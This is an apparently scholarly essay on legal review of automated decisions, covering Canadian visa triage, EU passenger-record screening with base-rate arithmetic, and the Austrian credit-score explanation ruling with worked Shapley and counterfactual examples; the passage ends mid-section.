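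Suppose two people submit equally thin business plans. A program classes one application as routine, and an officer approves it after a quick look. The program sends the other for close scrutiny, and the officer notices the thin plan and refuses. The stated reason is true and specific, and a court would probably uphold the refusal. But the applicants got different answers because of the sorting, which neither the refused applicant nor the judge can see from the reasons. If machine learning derived the sorting rule from past decisions, the rule could also repeat old discrimination across thousands of files, not just those handled by one prejudiced officer.

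In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, the lawyer for the applicants in *Mehrara*, argues that officers who see a high-risk flag are more likely to look for reasons to refuse. She cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application. In thousands of files, she has seen officers mention risk indicators only a handful of times. Another lawyer says that applicants have no formal way to challenge their triage class, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether triage played a role.

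IRCC replies that its tools are mainly rule-based and do not make or alter decisions. The evidence in *Mehrara* also described a firewall and an anti-bias process between IRCC's pattern-finding software and the risk indicators that appear in Chinook. Neither point shows how much a flag influences the officer who reads it. No one has independently reviewed whether the triage system produces uneven results, and Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, notes that applicants must prove an effect even though the information they would need is often unavailable.

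### Both arguments applied to one refusal

Imran Ilyas, an educator and entrepreneur from Pakistan, applied for a visitor visa to explore opening an education business in Canada. He enclosed financial documents and a letter about the educational institution he managed. In March 2024, an officer refused him in four sentences. Only one addressed his plans: "The applicant's stated business purpose is insufficiently substantiated." In the other three, the officer wrote that he or she had reviewed the application, was not satisfied that Ilyas would leave Canada, and had refused for these reasons.

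The officer's refusal contained only one of Olsen and colleagues' three elements, a legal ground. It gave no facts about Ilyas's evidence and did not connect that evidence to the conclusion. The Federal Court (2025) set the refusal aside because it could not trace any reasoning. It reached this decision without investigating how Chinook worked.

The minister's lawyers suggested that the officer may have been dissatisfied because Ilyas had sent no itinerary or similar documents. The judge agreed that this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it, but refused to add it afterwards. *Federal Court remits case* (Carolino, 2026) reports that a judge in *Bista* also stopped the minister's lawyers from filling gaps in the reasons. This rule keeps out reasons that lawyers supply in court, but it doesn't help judges detect a reason that an officer supplies after the sorting and before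 signing.

Ilyas also argued that Chinook had probably made the decision by itself, because three GCMS entries carried the same time, 4:47:48 pm. The judge found no evidence for this, and GCMS listed the officer's identification number. A tool that transfers a decision and its reasons together would probably produce identical times. In *Juarez Lopez*, the Federal Court (2025) held that a shared timestamp doesn't show how long the officer spent on the file. It upheld that refusal because the officer had explained, briefly but specifically, why a diploma in fitness training made little sense for an applicant who already had more advanced qualifications and worked in logistics.

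If Ilyas's officer had added the sentence "No itinerary or appointments support the planned market research," the refusal would probably have stood. Ilyas could also have checked that sentence against his application and sent an itinerary with the next one. That would have helped him more than a printout of Chinook's code, so the argument for legal reasons is right to that extent.

But the officer could have written the same sentence after noticing the gap unprompted, after searching for a weakness because of a flag, or after picking it from a list. Nothing in the judgment suggests a flag in this case. If there had been one, and officers regularly approved similar applicants without itineraries, the missing itinerary would not explain why the officer refused Ilyas in particular.

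To find out what made the difference, a judge would need the triage class, any flags the officer saw, and figures on how officers treated similar applications. None of these requires explaining how the officer's brain or the software works. IRCC already records risk indicators in GCMS, or "N/A" where there are none, so it could presumably record the triage class there too. Fear of helping fraudsters may justify withholding some of this information from applicants, but it is a weaker reason to withhold it from a judge.

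## Human review of computer matches in EU passenger screening

Canadian judges reviewing visa refusals could seldom tell whether a flag had influenced the officer, but in EU passenger screening the officer's review starts with a flag. Software checks every passenger on flights between the EU and other countries, and an officer must review each person it flags before passing the name to the police or another authority.

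A 2016 directive set up the EU's system for screening *passenger name records* (PNR), the information airlines collect when people book and check in. A record may contain the itinerary, contact details, travel agent, payment method, seat number and baggage. Passengers supply much of this information themselves, and nobody verifies it. Airlines send the records 24 to 48 hours before departure to a *passenger information unit*, a national office that searches them and decides which results to pass on.

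### From a booking to a hit

The unit's software compares each record with databases of wanted people and missing documents, such as the Schengen Information System, which European police and border authorities share. It can also compare the record with *pre-determined criteria*, which are search rules based on how offenders have travelled. These rules can pick out people the authorities have never heard of. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives the example of passengers who bought last-minute tickets in cash for a route popular with drug traffickers. Other rules look for luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay, or for a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose.

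EU law calls a positive result from the software a *hit*. It becomes a *match* only after an officer reviews it and concludes that another authority needs to act, though people often use "match" for both.

Before passing on a hit, the officer must decide whether there are grounds to reasonably suspect the passenger of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. A serious crime is an offence on the directive's list with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the crime must have at least an indirect link to air travel. The officer must also hold back the hit if there is reason to believe that the processing discriminated. A late booking paid in cash is somewhat relevant to suspicion, but it doesn't meet any of these conditions by itself.

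### Why most hits are wrong

Suppose the software screens one million passengers, of whom 100 are involved in serious crime. It flags 90 of those 100 and 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 1,000 people. Even at that low error rate, officers get about 1,090 hits, and about 92% of them are wrong.

The general formula needs three numbers. If *p* is the share of passengers who are involved, *s* the share of those people that the software flags, and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags, then:

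share of hits that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

| Involved, per million | Software flags, of those involved | Software flags, of everyone else | Right hits | Wrong hits | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.045% | 90 | 450 | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 99% |

Even if the software caught every offender, the share of hits that are wrong would barely change. Cutting false alarms by more than half would help a bit more, but most hits would still be wrong because offenders are so rare. Judging a hit by the software's error rate alone is the *base-rate fallacy*.

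With a false-alarm rate of 0.045%, five hits in six are wrong. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) reports that at least five of every six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 were found on review to be false hits.

The European Commission's published rates are close to "at least five out of six", but only the 2018 rates meet it. In 2019, the software flagged 0.59% of passengers and officers forwarded 0.11%, so they dropped about 81% of the people flagged. In 2018, the rates were 0.25% and 0.04%, so they dropped 84%.

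Some units drop hits that identify the right person if the alert concerns an offence outside the directive, so a dropped hit is not always a wrong one. Passing someone on does not prove guilt either. For every million passengers in 2019, officers received 5,900 hits and passed on 1,100. If only 100 of the million were involved, as in the invented example, then at least 1,000 of the 1,100 were not, and about 98% of the 5,900 hits were wrong. The real number of offenders is unknown, and in some countries the authorities tell the units little about what happened to the people they passed on.

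The Court accepted the system despite these errors because the system had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. But the Court held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on officers checking the hits properly. In *The Future of the European Security Architecture*, a collection by Brouwer, Guild and colleagues (2023), the legal scholars Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula object that the judges never said how many false hits would be too many. The judges also didn't address the base-rate problem, although it came up at the hearing. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officers can meaningfully review thousands of false hits. At the 2019 rate, a unit covering ten million passengers a year would receive about 160 hits a day.

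The Commission defends the system's usefulness with case studies. In one, three children were flying alone, and the person waiting for them was a convicted sex offender. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, replied in a letter that thirteen such cases, presented without detailed circumstances, could not show that the system as a whole was necessary.

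### What the judgment requires

The case began when the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data. Belgium's constitutional court sent questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice left the directive in force but read a long list of conditions into it, and Thönnes (2022) titled his commentary on the ruling *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

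Units may compare passenger records only with databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have under alert, not with any data that intelligence agencies or companies hold. Their screening criteria must target people whom one might reasonably suspect, and must take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances. Units must revise the criteria regularly to reduce false hits. The criteria may describe how passengers prepare and make their journeys, but may not rely, directly or through a proxy, on characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion.

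In paragraph 194, the Court concluded from the word "pre-determined" that units may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added in paragraph 195 that it might be impossible to understand why such a program produced a hit. The officer's review could then become redundant, and passengers might lose their right to an effective remedy because they could not show that the result was discriminatory.

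Under paragraphs 205 and 206, each country must give officers clear and precise rules for the review, so that a unit treats similar hits alike, and the unit must set objective *review criteria*. Officers use these criteria to check whether, and how far, a hit concerns someone who may be involved in the relevant crimes, and whether the processing discriminated. If the officer and the software disagree, the authority that receives the result should prefer the officer's conclusion.

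Under paragraph 207, the unit must document all the processing, including the human review, so that its lawfulness can be verified later. A file containing only the words "reviewed, passed on" would do little to make that possible.

Paragraphs 210 to 212 set out who may see what. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, and how officers review hits, well enough to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. Once there is a court case, the judges must have an opportunity to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must have the same opportunity, except where State security is under threat. The unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national supervisory authority can investigate them.

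An EU judge can therefore ask how a person came to an officer's attention, information that was missing in the Canadian cases. But passengers have to know about a match before they can challenge it. Thönnes and Vavoula infer from the judgment that authorities must notify people about confirmed hits, which neither the directive nor most national laws expressly required in 2023. Without a notice, a passenger whom customs officers search on arrival may well assume the search was random.

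### What the officer needs beside the hit

The judgment requires review criteria but supplies none, and Thönnes and Vavoula complain that it gives countries too little guidance on writing them. The criteria could start from the base-rate calculation. Since most hits are wrong, the officer needs information that the hit doesn't contain.

| | Hit from a database | Hit from criteria |
|---|---|---|
| What the hit shows | A name or document agrees with an alert | A booking fits a rule |
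| What could prove it false | Another date of birth or passport number, or a withdrawn alert | An innocent reason for the unusual booking |
| What the officer needs | Passport data, and the alert's date, issuer and offence | The rule, the booking details that triggered it, the experience behind it and its past results |

The main difficulty with a database hit is often confirming the passenger's identity. The European Commission's example of a false hit is a passenger who has the same name as a person on a watch list. A passport number may settle this, but airlines generally collect passport data at check-in, a day or more after the booking record has reached the unit. Receiving PNR data early gives the police time to prepare an arrest, so the officer may have to choose between acting early on a name and waiting for proof. Even when the identity is certain, the officer has to know whether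 the alert is current and concerns a crime that the directive covers.

A hit from criteria is harder to review because there is no wanted person to compare the passenger with. Rereading the booking won't help much, since the late purchase and cash payment that worry the officer also triggered the rule. In the first invented example, the hit raises the chance that the passenger is involved from 0.01% to about 8%. If the officer then finds something in the passenger's travel history that is ten times as common among offenders as among innocent people who fit the rule, the odds rise from 90:1,000 to 900:1,000, and the chance rises to 47%. An equally strong exonerating fact, perhaps a cancelled direct flight that explains the detour, would instead reduce the chance from 8% to below 1%.

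One of the Commission's case studies seems to have followed this pattern. The criteria suggested that a passenger might be on the way to a terrorist training camp. The travel history then showed many earlier trips to the same destination and attempts to conceal it. The authorities later confirmed that the passenger was involved in a violent extremist organisation.

The Court doesn't express reasonable suspicion as a percentage, and officers can't calculate one for real passengers because they don't have the figures. But a unit could adopt a review criterion that requires at least one independent fact before an officer forwards a criteria-based match. The unit could also require officers to record any exonerating fact they looked for.

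Seeing each rule's past results would also help the officer. If a rule has produced 200 hits and the authorities have confirmed two, the officer should know this before deciding, and the unit should probably drop the rule. Some units test new rules on old bookings, which shows how many people a rule would flag but not how many of them were guilty. To find that out, the units need feedback from the authorities, who sometimes refuse to give it, citing confidentiality or data protection.

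### Does paragraph 194 ban machine learning?

Access Now, a digital rights group, reads the judgment as prohibiting self-learning systems in any step that leads to automated profiling of passengers. The judgment gives this reading some support. The judges put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if the two were the same, and their concern about opacity applies to many models whether or not they keep learning.

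On a narrower reading, paragraph 194 excludes only systems that change their criteria or weights without human supervision. A unit could then let a program search old cases for patterns, have people examine and approve the resulting criteria, and freeze them before use. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards, also writing in the collection by Brouwer and colleagues, calls the passage ambiguous but thinks it seems to allow machine learning to set criteria under very strict conditions. A frozen model goes out of date as travellers' habits change, but Gerards points out that people can easily lose track of how a model works if it keeps updating itself.

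The narrower reading is probably better. If the judges had wanted to exclude all machine learning, they would not have needed to mention human intervention or review. Fixed criteria are also pre-determined in the ordinary sense, even if a program first found the pattern.

Being frozen doesn't by itself make a model acceptable for a unit to use. A program might analyse old cases and produce the rule "one-way ticket, bought within 24 hours, paid in cash", which the unit's staff then test and adopt. An officer can check a hit from this rule against the booking and ask whether there is an innocent explanation. But if a frozen neural network gives a passenger only a score of 0.83, the officer can't tell from the score what to check.

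### Excluding designs that cannot explain their hits

Paragraph 195 counts against the neural network whether or not it keeps learning. An officer may pass on a hit only after checking that it supports a reasonable suspicion and doesn't result from discrimination. If it is impossible to tell from the design what produced the hit, nobody can check it for discrimination, and checking for reasonable suspicion becomes very difficult. The unit then could not lawfully pass on the tool's results, however accurate they were on average.

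An officer may not need to know why the software picked someone out in order to suspect them. If the travel history and other records are damning enough, they can support a suspicion whatever the network did. The same applies to anonymous tips, where what counts is whether police find independent evidence afterwards.

Human review of individual matches doesn't work for discrimination because, as with visa triage in Canada, each decision can have a sound reason even when the selection is unequal. If the software picks out members of one ethnic group more often, officers will find more of the offenders in that group and miss similar offenders in others. To detect this, someone has to be able to examine how the software selects people, which courts are also entitled to do under paragraph 211.

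The argument is weaker for database hits, because an officer can check a suggested match against a passport even though the program that compares names in different alphabets may be opaque. The argument also depends on whether a program can be designed to show the reasons for its hits. The Court wrote that it "might be impossible" to understand why a program arrived at a hit, which leaves open the possibility that a supplier could provide a faithful explanation of each one.

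### Gerards's objection to human review

The judgment relies heavily on people to correct the software, but Gerards doubts that they can do this as well as it requires. She notes that the judges allow authorities to base criteria on their own experience of how offenders behave. In her view, this effectively has people do the predictive algorithm's job, and because people are also prone to stereotypes, it replaces one risk of discrimination with another. She doesn't think it obvious that human profiling produces fewer false hits than an algorithm or is more transparent.

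Thönnes and Vavoula add that reviewers may follow the software selectively, accepting a result when it fits their prejudices and questioning it when it doesn't. An officer who distrusts a certain group may confirm false matches for its members while carefully correcting those for other people. Police who receive the confirmed matches are unlikely to notice these errors if they share the officer's bias.

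Gerards finds the Court's procedural safeguards, such as written review criteria, documentation and access for courts and supervisors, more useful than its general appeal to human intervention. She would have liked the judges to also require safeguards against discrimination in the programming and training of the software.

Her preference for procedure seems right, because a written record makes an officer's stereotypes easier to find. If officers must note which independent fact persuaded them, a supervisor can compare how much evidence they required for different passengers. A practical obstacle is that units must not process data revealing ethnic origin or religion, and national authorities told the European Commission that their systems block or delete such data. They concluded that this makes it impossible to design criteria based on these characteristics. But a rule about routes and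 cash payments can still put one group at a disadvantage, and this is hard for a unit to measure if it has deleted the relevant data.

### How governments have responded

After the judgment, governments worried most visibly about which flights they could still screen. The Court allows them to screen all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise they must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* describes a note from the Czech presidency of the Council, which saw "strong operational reasons" to keep screening these flights and proposed exploring alternatives that might comply with the ruling. In November 2022, members of the European Parliament worried that governments were trying to circumvent the ruling. The Commission assured them that governments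 wanted to comply, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*.

An administrative court in Wiesbaden, Germany, decided that parliament had to reform the passenger data law and could not leave the whole task to the passenger information unit. Thönnes and Vavoula see this as a matter of democratic legitimacy because they consider the purpose of human review too important for the executive to define alone.

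In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) still urged national lawmakers to amend their laws "as soon as possible". The Board wants units to apply the test of reasonable suspicion before they run a search, as well as when they review a hit. The facts behind the targeting must be able to support such a suspicion, and evidence must support the link between passenger data and a crime. A police officer's purely subjective expectation is not enough, which partly answers Gerards's objection.

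The European Data Protection Board recommends that governments generally reassess their selection of flights within the EU at least every six months. It accepts that a small country with few airports may end up selecting practically all of these flights, as long as it has assessed each one individually. A 2025 EU regulation sets criteria for the selection, and the Board considers them consistent with the judgment. Individual countries are still responsible for writing clear rules for reviewing hits.

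Airlines flying from the EU now also share passenger records with Iceland and Switzerland, under agreements that took effect on 1 December 2026 (Nandkeolyar, 2026, *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland*).

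## Explaining an Austrian credit score so that it can be challenged

When a company sells phone or electricity contracts online, software may fetch a customer's credit score, compare it with a pass mark and send a refusal without the human review that passenger screening requires before anyone acts on a hit. The rejected customer is then the first person to question the output, and the assessor is the authority or judge who hears the complaint. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 of the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading EU ruling on what the customer and the assessor may each find out.

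### A refusal over ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator cited her credit standing, relying on an automated assessment by a credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which applies when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, but Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and she couldn't work out from this how it had arrived at her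 score.

The agency disclosed nothing more after losing. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the agency had already explained enough. She sued again, and in February 2022 Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, sent a long list of questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won.

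According to the information the agency disclosed, CK's credit standing was very good, yet the operator had turned her down over 10 euros a month. The Vienna judge thought it highly likely that the agency's information was false. Another possibility was that the agency had produced one profile for the operator and shown CK a different one. The Court of Justice didn't establish what had happened, but it held that if there was a second profile, CK was entitled to see it and to have the agency explain why the two results differed. Otherwise, the agency could have given her a clear explanation of a score that had nothing to do with the refusal.

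### Who made the decision?

Credit agencies used to argue that they only supply a score and that the bank or phone company makes the decision. Blasek (2025), in conference slides on German credit scoring, shows how this left people without an explanation of their scores. The bank gave no information about a score it had bought, and the agency gave only general information because the decision was the bank's.

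The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that automatically calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a company's decision depends decisively on that score. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, notes that the ruling left open when a score is no longer decisive and how anyone could prove it.

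### What the agency must explain

The Court of Justice held that CK can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful to how her result was produced, so a brochure about credit scoring in general isn't enough.

The judges based this on the explanation's purpose. The GDPR lets people respond to an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons. The judges also compared translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch version has a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant" and the Polish one for "important", while the English and German words can also imply that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an agency must give information that is both relevant and understandable.

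Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. Either could be complete and accurate and still leave CK with no idea what to dispute. The objection seems to be to complexity rather than mathematics, so a short table of points might well be acceptable. An agency can't avoid the duty by claiming that its method is too complicated to explain.

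CK must at least be able to tell which of her data the agency used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how it used them, though the release doesn't bind the Court. The judges suggested telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result, and left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be transparent enough. The suggestion is attractive because such an explanation can be short, requires no mathematics and concerns her own case.

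The opening words of Article 15(1) give CK a separate right to see her data and check whether they are correct. She needs both rights, because an explanation of how an unpaid bill lowered her score won't show whether the bill is hers.

### What a judge may see

Before turning to the Court of Justice, the Vienna court asked a university professor what the agency would have to disclose. The professor's list went far beyond a plain explanation and included CK's data, the formula, the number the agency had assigned to each item, and the neighbouring values at which that number would change. For instance, an agency that gives 5 points for ages 30 to 39 would also have to state the points for ages 29 and 40.

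With this information, someone could recalculate CK's score. But the agency might have made up a formula that happened to fit that score, so the professor also wanted a list of at least 100 scores that the agency had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after CK's. The agency would have to document every one, or at least 25 that the court picked, and explain any that didn't fit the formula. If doubts remained, an expert would inspect the agency's computer systems.

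Such a test involves the agency's secrets and other people's data. The Court of Justice held that an agency that wants to protect either must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court hearing the case, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. German law had also favoured the agencies. Blasek recalls that in 2014, under the previous data protection act, Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected SCHUFA's formula, weights and comparison groups as trade secrets.

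CK therefore needs a short account that she can argue with, whereas a judge needs enough detail to check whether that account is true. The professor's list works well for the judge but poorly for CK, although the Court of Justice didn't prescribe it. One drawback is that CK may have to trust a check that she can't repeat. A legal commentary, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), calls the ruling a first step because consumers still have no direct right to the weights.

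### From the ruling to late 2026

Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority sent a circular to the credit agencies' trade association (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The authority told agencies to expect a high standard. A general description of scoring would probably not be enough. Agencies had to explain the individual case, and those that failed to do so could be fined.

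In May 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled on a similar complaint, apparently against the same agency that had scored CK. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the agency had denied holding any specific scores for the complainant. The proceedings revealed that it had sent companies ratings in 2016 and 2018 meaning "very good creditworthiness". The agency claimed trade secrecy but, despite repeated requests, never gave the judges the supposedly secret information. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain its logic.

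Datenschutzbehörde (2025) applied the new standard in September to a man who had tried to get an energy contract through an agent. Within a minute he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit standing. The energy company, which handles up to 10,000 applications a month, had relied on a score from the agency KSV1870. The company referred him to KSV1870, which replied that the company had made the decision. After he objected, KSV1870 rechecked his score manually and improved it. The energy company eventually offered him a different tariff, but by then he had signed a less favourable contract elsewhere.

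The authority concluded that nobody could have checked the application, made a decision and written the message in one minute. It ordered both companies to explain how important each piece of data was to the score and how it influenced the result, in terms an average person can understand. The order goes further than the Court of Justice's suggestion to explain how different data would have changed the result, and comes close to requiring a feature attribution.

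In Germany, the administrative court in Wiesbaden reached a similar result in late 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the case of a woman with a score of 85.96% whose loan application failed. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, the judges found that abstract information was not enough and required the data protection authority to act against SCHUFA, but let the authority choose how. PwC Legal reports that SCHUFA's 2026 score uses only 12 factors, such as the number of credit cards someone has and the age of the oldest one. That should make individual explanations easier to write.

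In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court limited who can use the right (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and the lower court thought it was enough that the score *could* have affected him. The higher court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not identified any specific decision based on the score. A regional court in Bavaria had made it easier for claimants by presuming, unless someone proved otherwise, that a company that pays for a score relies decisively on it (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). But this presumption doesn't help someone who can't show that there was a decision, so the two emails from the energy company turned out to be valuable evidence.

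On the same day, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof ruled in another case that the general economic statistics an agency uses to calculate a score are not personal data. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* stresses that the court left open whether an agency must disclose such statistics when it explains its scoring logic. A customer can therefore obtain her own address and score as personal data, but may need to invoke the right to an explanation to learn what the agency assumes about people who live nearby.

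### A scorecard with four inputs

Researchers have rated explanation methods against the EU's AI Act and tested them on users. A small invented example is enough to show what the two main methods can establish. Suppose a credit agency starts everyone at 50 points and adds or deducts points for four inputs, and a phone company accepts anyone with at least 60 points. The table compares one applicant with the average of all applicants.

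| Input | Rule | Applicant | Her points | Average | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 50 | | 50 | | 50 |
| Years at current address | 2 per year | 4 | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| Years since first bank account | 1 per year | 9 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Unpaid bills on file | −15 each | 1 | −15 | 0.2 | −3 |
| District | 10 if few residents default, otherwise 0 | Otherwise | 0 | 60% get the 10 points | 6 |
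| **Total** | | | **52** | | **79** |

The applicant is 8 points short of the pass mark and 27 points below the average.

### Dividing the shortfall among the inputs

A feature attribution divides the 27 points among the four inputs. The usual method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the people involved. It starts with the average applicant and replaces the four values with the real applicant's, one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. Because the change for each input can depend on the order, the method repeats this for all 24 orders and averages the changes for each input.

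As a formula, the attribution for input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that doesn't include *i*. The term *v(S)* is the average score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have values drawn from the comparison group. The second bracket is the change in the average score when input *i* is added to *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

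On this scorecard the order makes no difference. Replacing 7 years at an address with 4 always costs 6 points, whatever the other values are. For any score that simply adds up points like this, the formula shrinks to:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (applicant's value − average value)

where *wᵢ* is the number of points per unit. The calculation is then short:

- Address: 2 × (4 − 7) = −6
- Bank account: 1 × (9 − 12) = −3
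- Unpaid bills: −15 × (1 − 0.2) = −12
- District: 10 × (0 − 0.6) = −6

These add up to −27, as they should.

The longer formula is needed when inputs interact. Suppose the agency deducted another 10 points from anyone who has an unpaid bill and has lived at their address for less than five years. Compared with a typical person to whom neither applies, the Shapley method would assign 5 of those points to the bill and 5 to the address, because each comes second and triggers the deduction in half of the orders in which the two can be considered.

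The attribution also depends on the comparison group. If the agency compared the applicant only with people in her own type of district, the average for that input would be 0 points and the attribution for district would change from −6 to 0. Her score would still be 52, and she would still not have received the 10 points. An attribution that doesn't name its comparison group is therefore of little use to a judge who suspects discrimination.

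### Finding the smallest change that would have been enough

A counterfactual explanation starts from the pass mark, not the average. It looks for the altered application *x′* that is closest to the real application *x* and still scores at least 60. "Closest" needs a definition because nobody can directly compare a year at an address with an unpaid bill. One common solution is to divide each change by *sᵢ*, the amount by which applicants typically differ on that input, and add up the results:

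distance = Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ÷ sᵢ

We assume that applicants typically differ by 5 years on each of the first two inputs and by 0.5 on each of the others. The better type of district counts as 1 and the other as 0. Changing one input at a time gives four ways to pass.

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years at the address, not 4 | 60 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |
| 17 years since first bank account, not 9 | 60 | 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 |
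| No unpaid bill | 67 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 |
| Other type of district | 62 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 |

The smallest change that would have let the applicant pass is four more years at the same address. No combination of changes is smaller, because years at the address add the most points for a given distance. The agency could truthfully write, "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for eight years." That seems to be the kind of statement the Court of Justice had in mind, but it is the least useful of the four to this applicant. She can't dispute how long she has lived there if the agency has it right, and the statement leaves out the bill and the district.

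### Which legal question does each method answer?

If the applicant wants to know whether her *data are accurate*, the attribution shows which entry to check first. The unpaid bill lowered her score the most, so she should ask where that entry came from. Neither method can show whether the entry is true. To check that, she needs the entry itself and its provenance. The counterfactual shows what a correction would achieve. If the bill belongs to someone with the same name, her score rises to 67 and she passes. If the agency's only mistake was to record four years at her address instead of five, her score rises to 54 and she still fails. She can have that mistake corrected too, but it didn't cause the refusal.

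A judge can test whether the agency used a forbidden input by changing that input and keeping everything else the same. In the applicant's case, changing the district turns a refusal into an acceptance. If she had two unpaid bills, her score would be 37, and the better type of district would raise it only to 47, so she would be refused either way. A judge who looked only at the outcome might conclude that the agency hadn't used the district. The district's attribution would still be −6, provided that the comparison group included people from both types of district.

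The applicant's file cannot show whether the district is a proxy for ethnic origin. The judge would need figures on who lives in each type of district, and probably the agency's reasons for including the district as an input.

A flawless attribution doesn't show that the agency followed its stated rule, because anyone can calculate one from a rule the agency never used. The judge should first recalculate the score from the scorecard and compare it with the one the phone company received. If the scorecard gives 52 and the company received 47, the explanation is missing something. CK's case suggests that this simple comparison is worth making.

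A matching result doesn't prove that the agency stated the scorecard correctly either. The agency could have misstated five numbers, the starting points and four weights, and countless combinations of them produce 52 for one applicant. The Vienna expert's comparison scores are needed for this reason. Five sufficiently different cases would determine the five numbers, and the other 95 would test them. A more complicated model would require many more cases, and inspecting the system may then be the only thorough check.

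### Inputs that move together

In the example, the applicant and the average person both opened their first bank account five years before moving to their current address. If this were true of everyone, the agency could drop the bank account from its scorecard, start at 55 points and give 3 points for each year at the address without changing anyone's score. This applicant's score would still be 55 + 12 − 15 + 0 = 52.

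However, the attributions would change from −6 to −9 points for the address and from −3 to 0 for the bank account. Both sets of attributions are accurate for their own scorecards, but nobody could tell from even 100 comparison scores which scorecard the agency had used. Real inputs are rarely correlated this perfectly, but the closer they come, the harder it is to tell such scorecards apart.

Some versions of the Shapley method account for such links by filling in missing values only from people who resemble the applicant. If the agency used the second scorecard, such a version would divide the −9 points equally and give the bank account −4.5, even though the software never uses it. A judge who asked whether the agency had used a forbidden input could get the wrong answer. The ordinary version correctly gives an unused input 0, but it doesn't show when a permitted input carries the same information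 as a forbidden one.

Counterfactuals can also give the applicant bad advice about the future. The statement about eight years at her address correctly explains the refusal, but following it would make her wait four more years when three are enough. Her bank account gets older while she stays at her address, so if nothing else changes, she gains 3 points a year and reaches 61 after three years.

### An agency's choice of counterfactual

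All four single changes in the table are valid, and so are many combinations. An agency that is free to choose among them will be tempted to pick the one that causes it the least trouble. It can do this without lying, because it can make almost any of them the "smallest" by changing the definition of distance, and the customer will probably never see that definition.

The obvious solution is to report one counterfactual for every input that could have changed the result by itself. With four inputs, or even SCHUFA's 12, the list fits on a page. It should include inputs that the customer can't change, such as her age. People who design these explanations as advice often leave such inputs out because nobody can act on them, but someone checking for discrimination needs to see them most of all.

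### Explanations of a model the agency didn't use

An exact Shapley calculation needs *v(S)* for every possible set of inputs. Four inputs have 16 sets, but 40 have more than a trillion. Programs therefore usually examine a sample of the sets, use shortcuts that work for certain kinds of model, or fit a simpler model that behaves like the original for most people. Attributions from the simpler model describe that model and may be wrong about the original.

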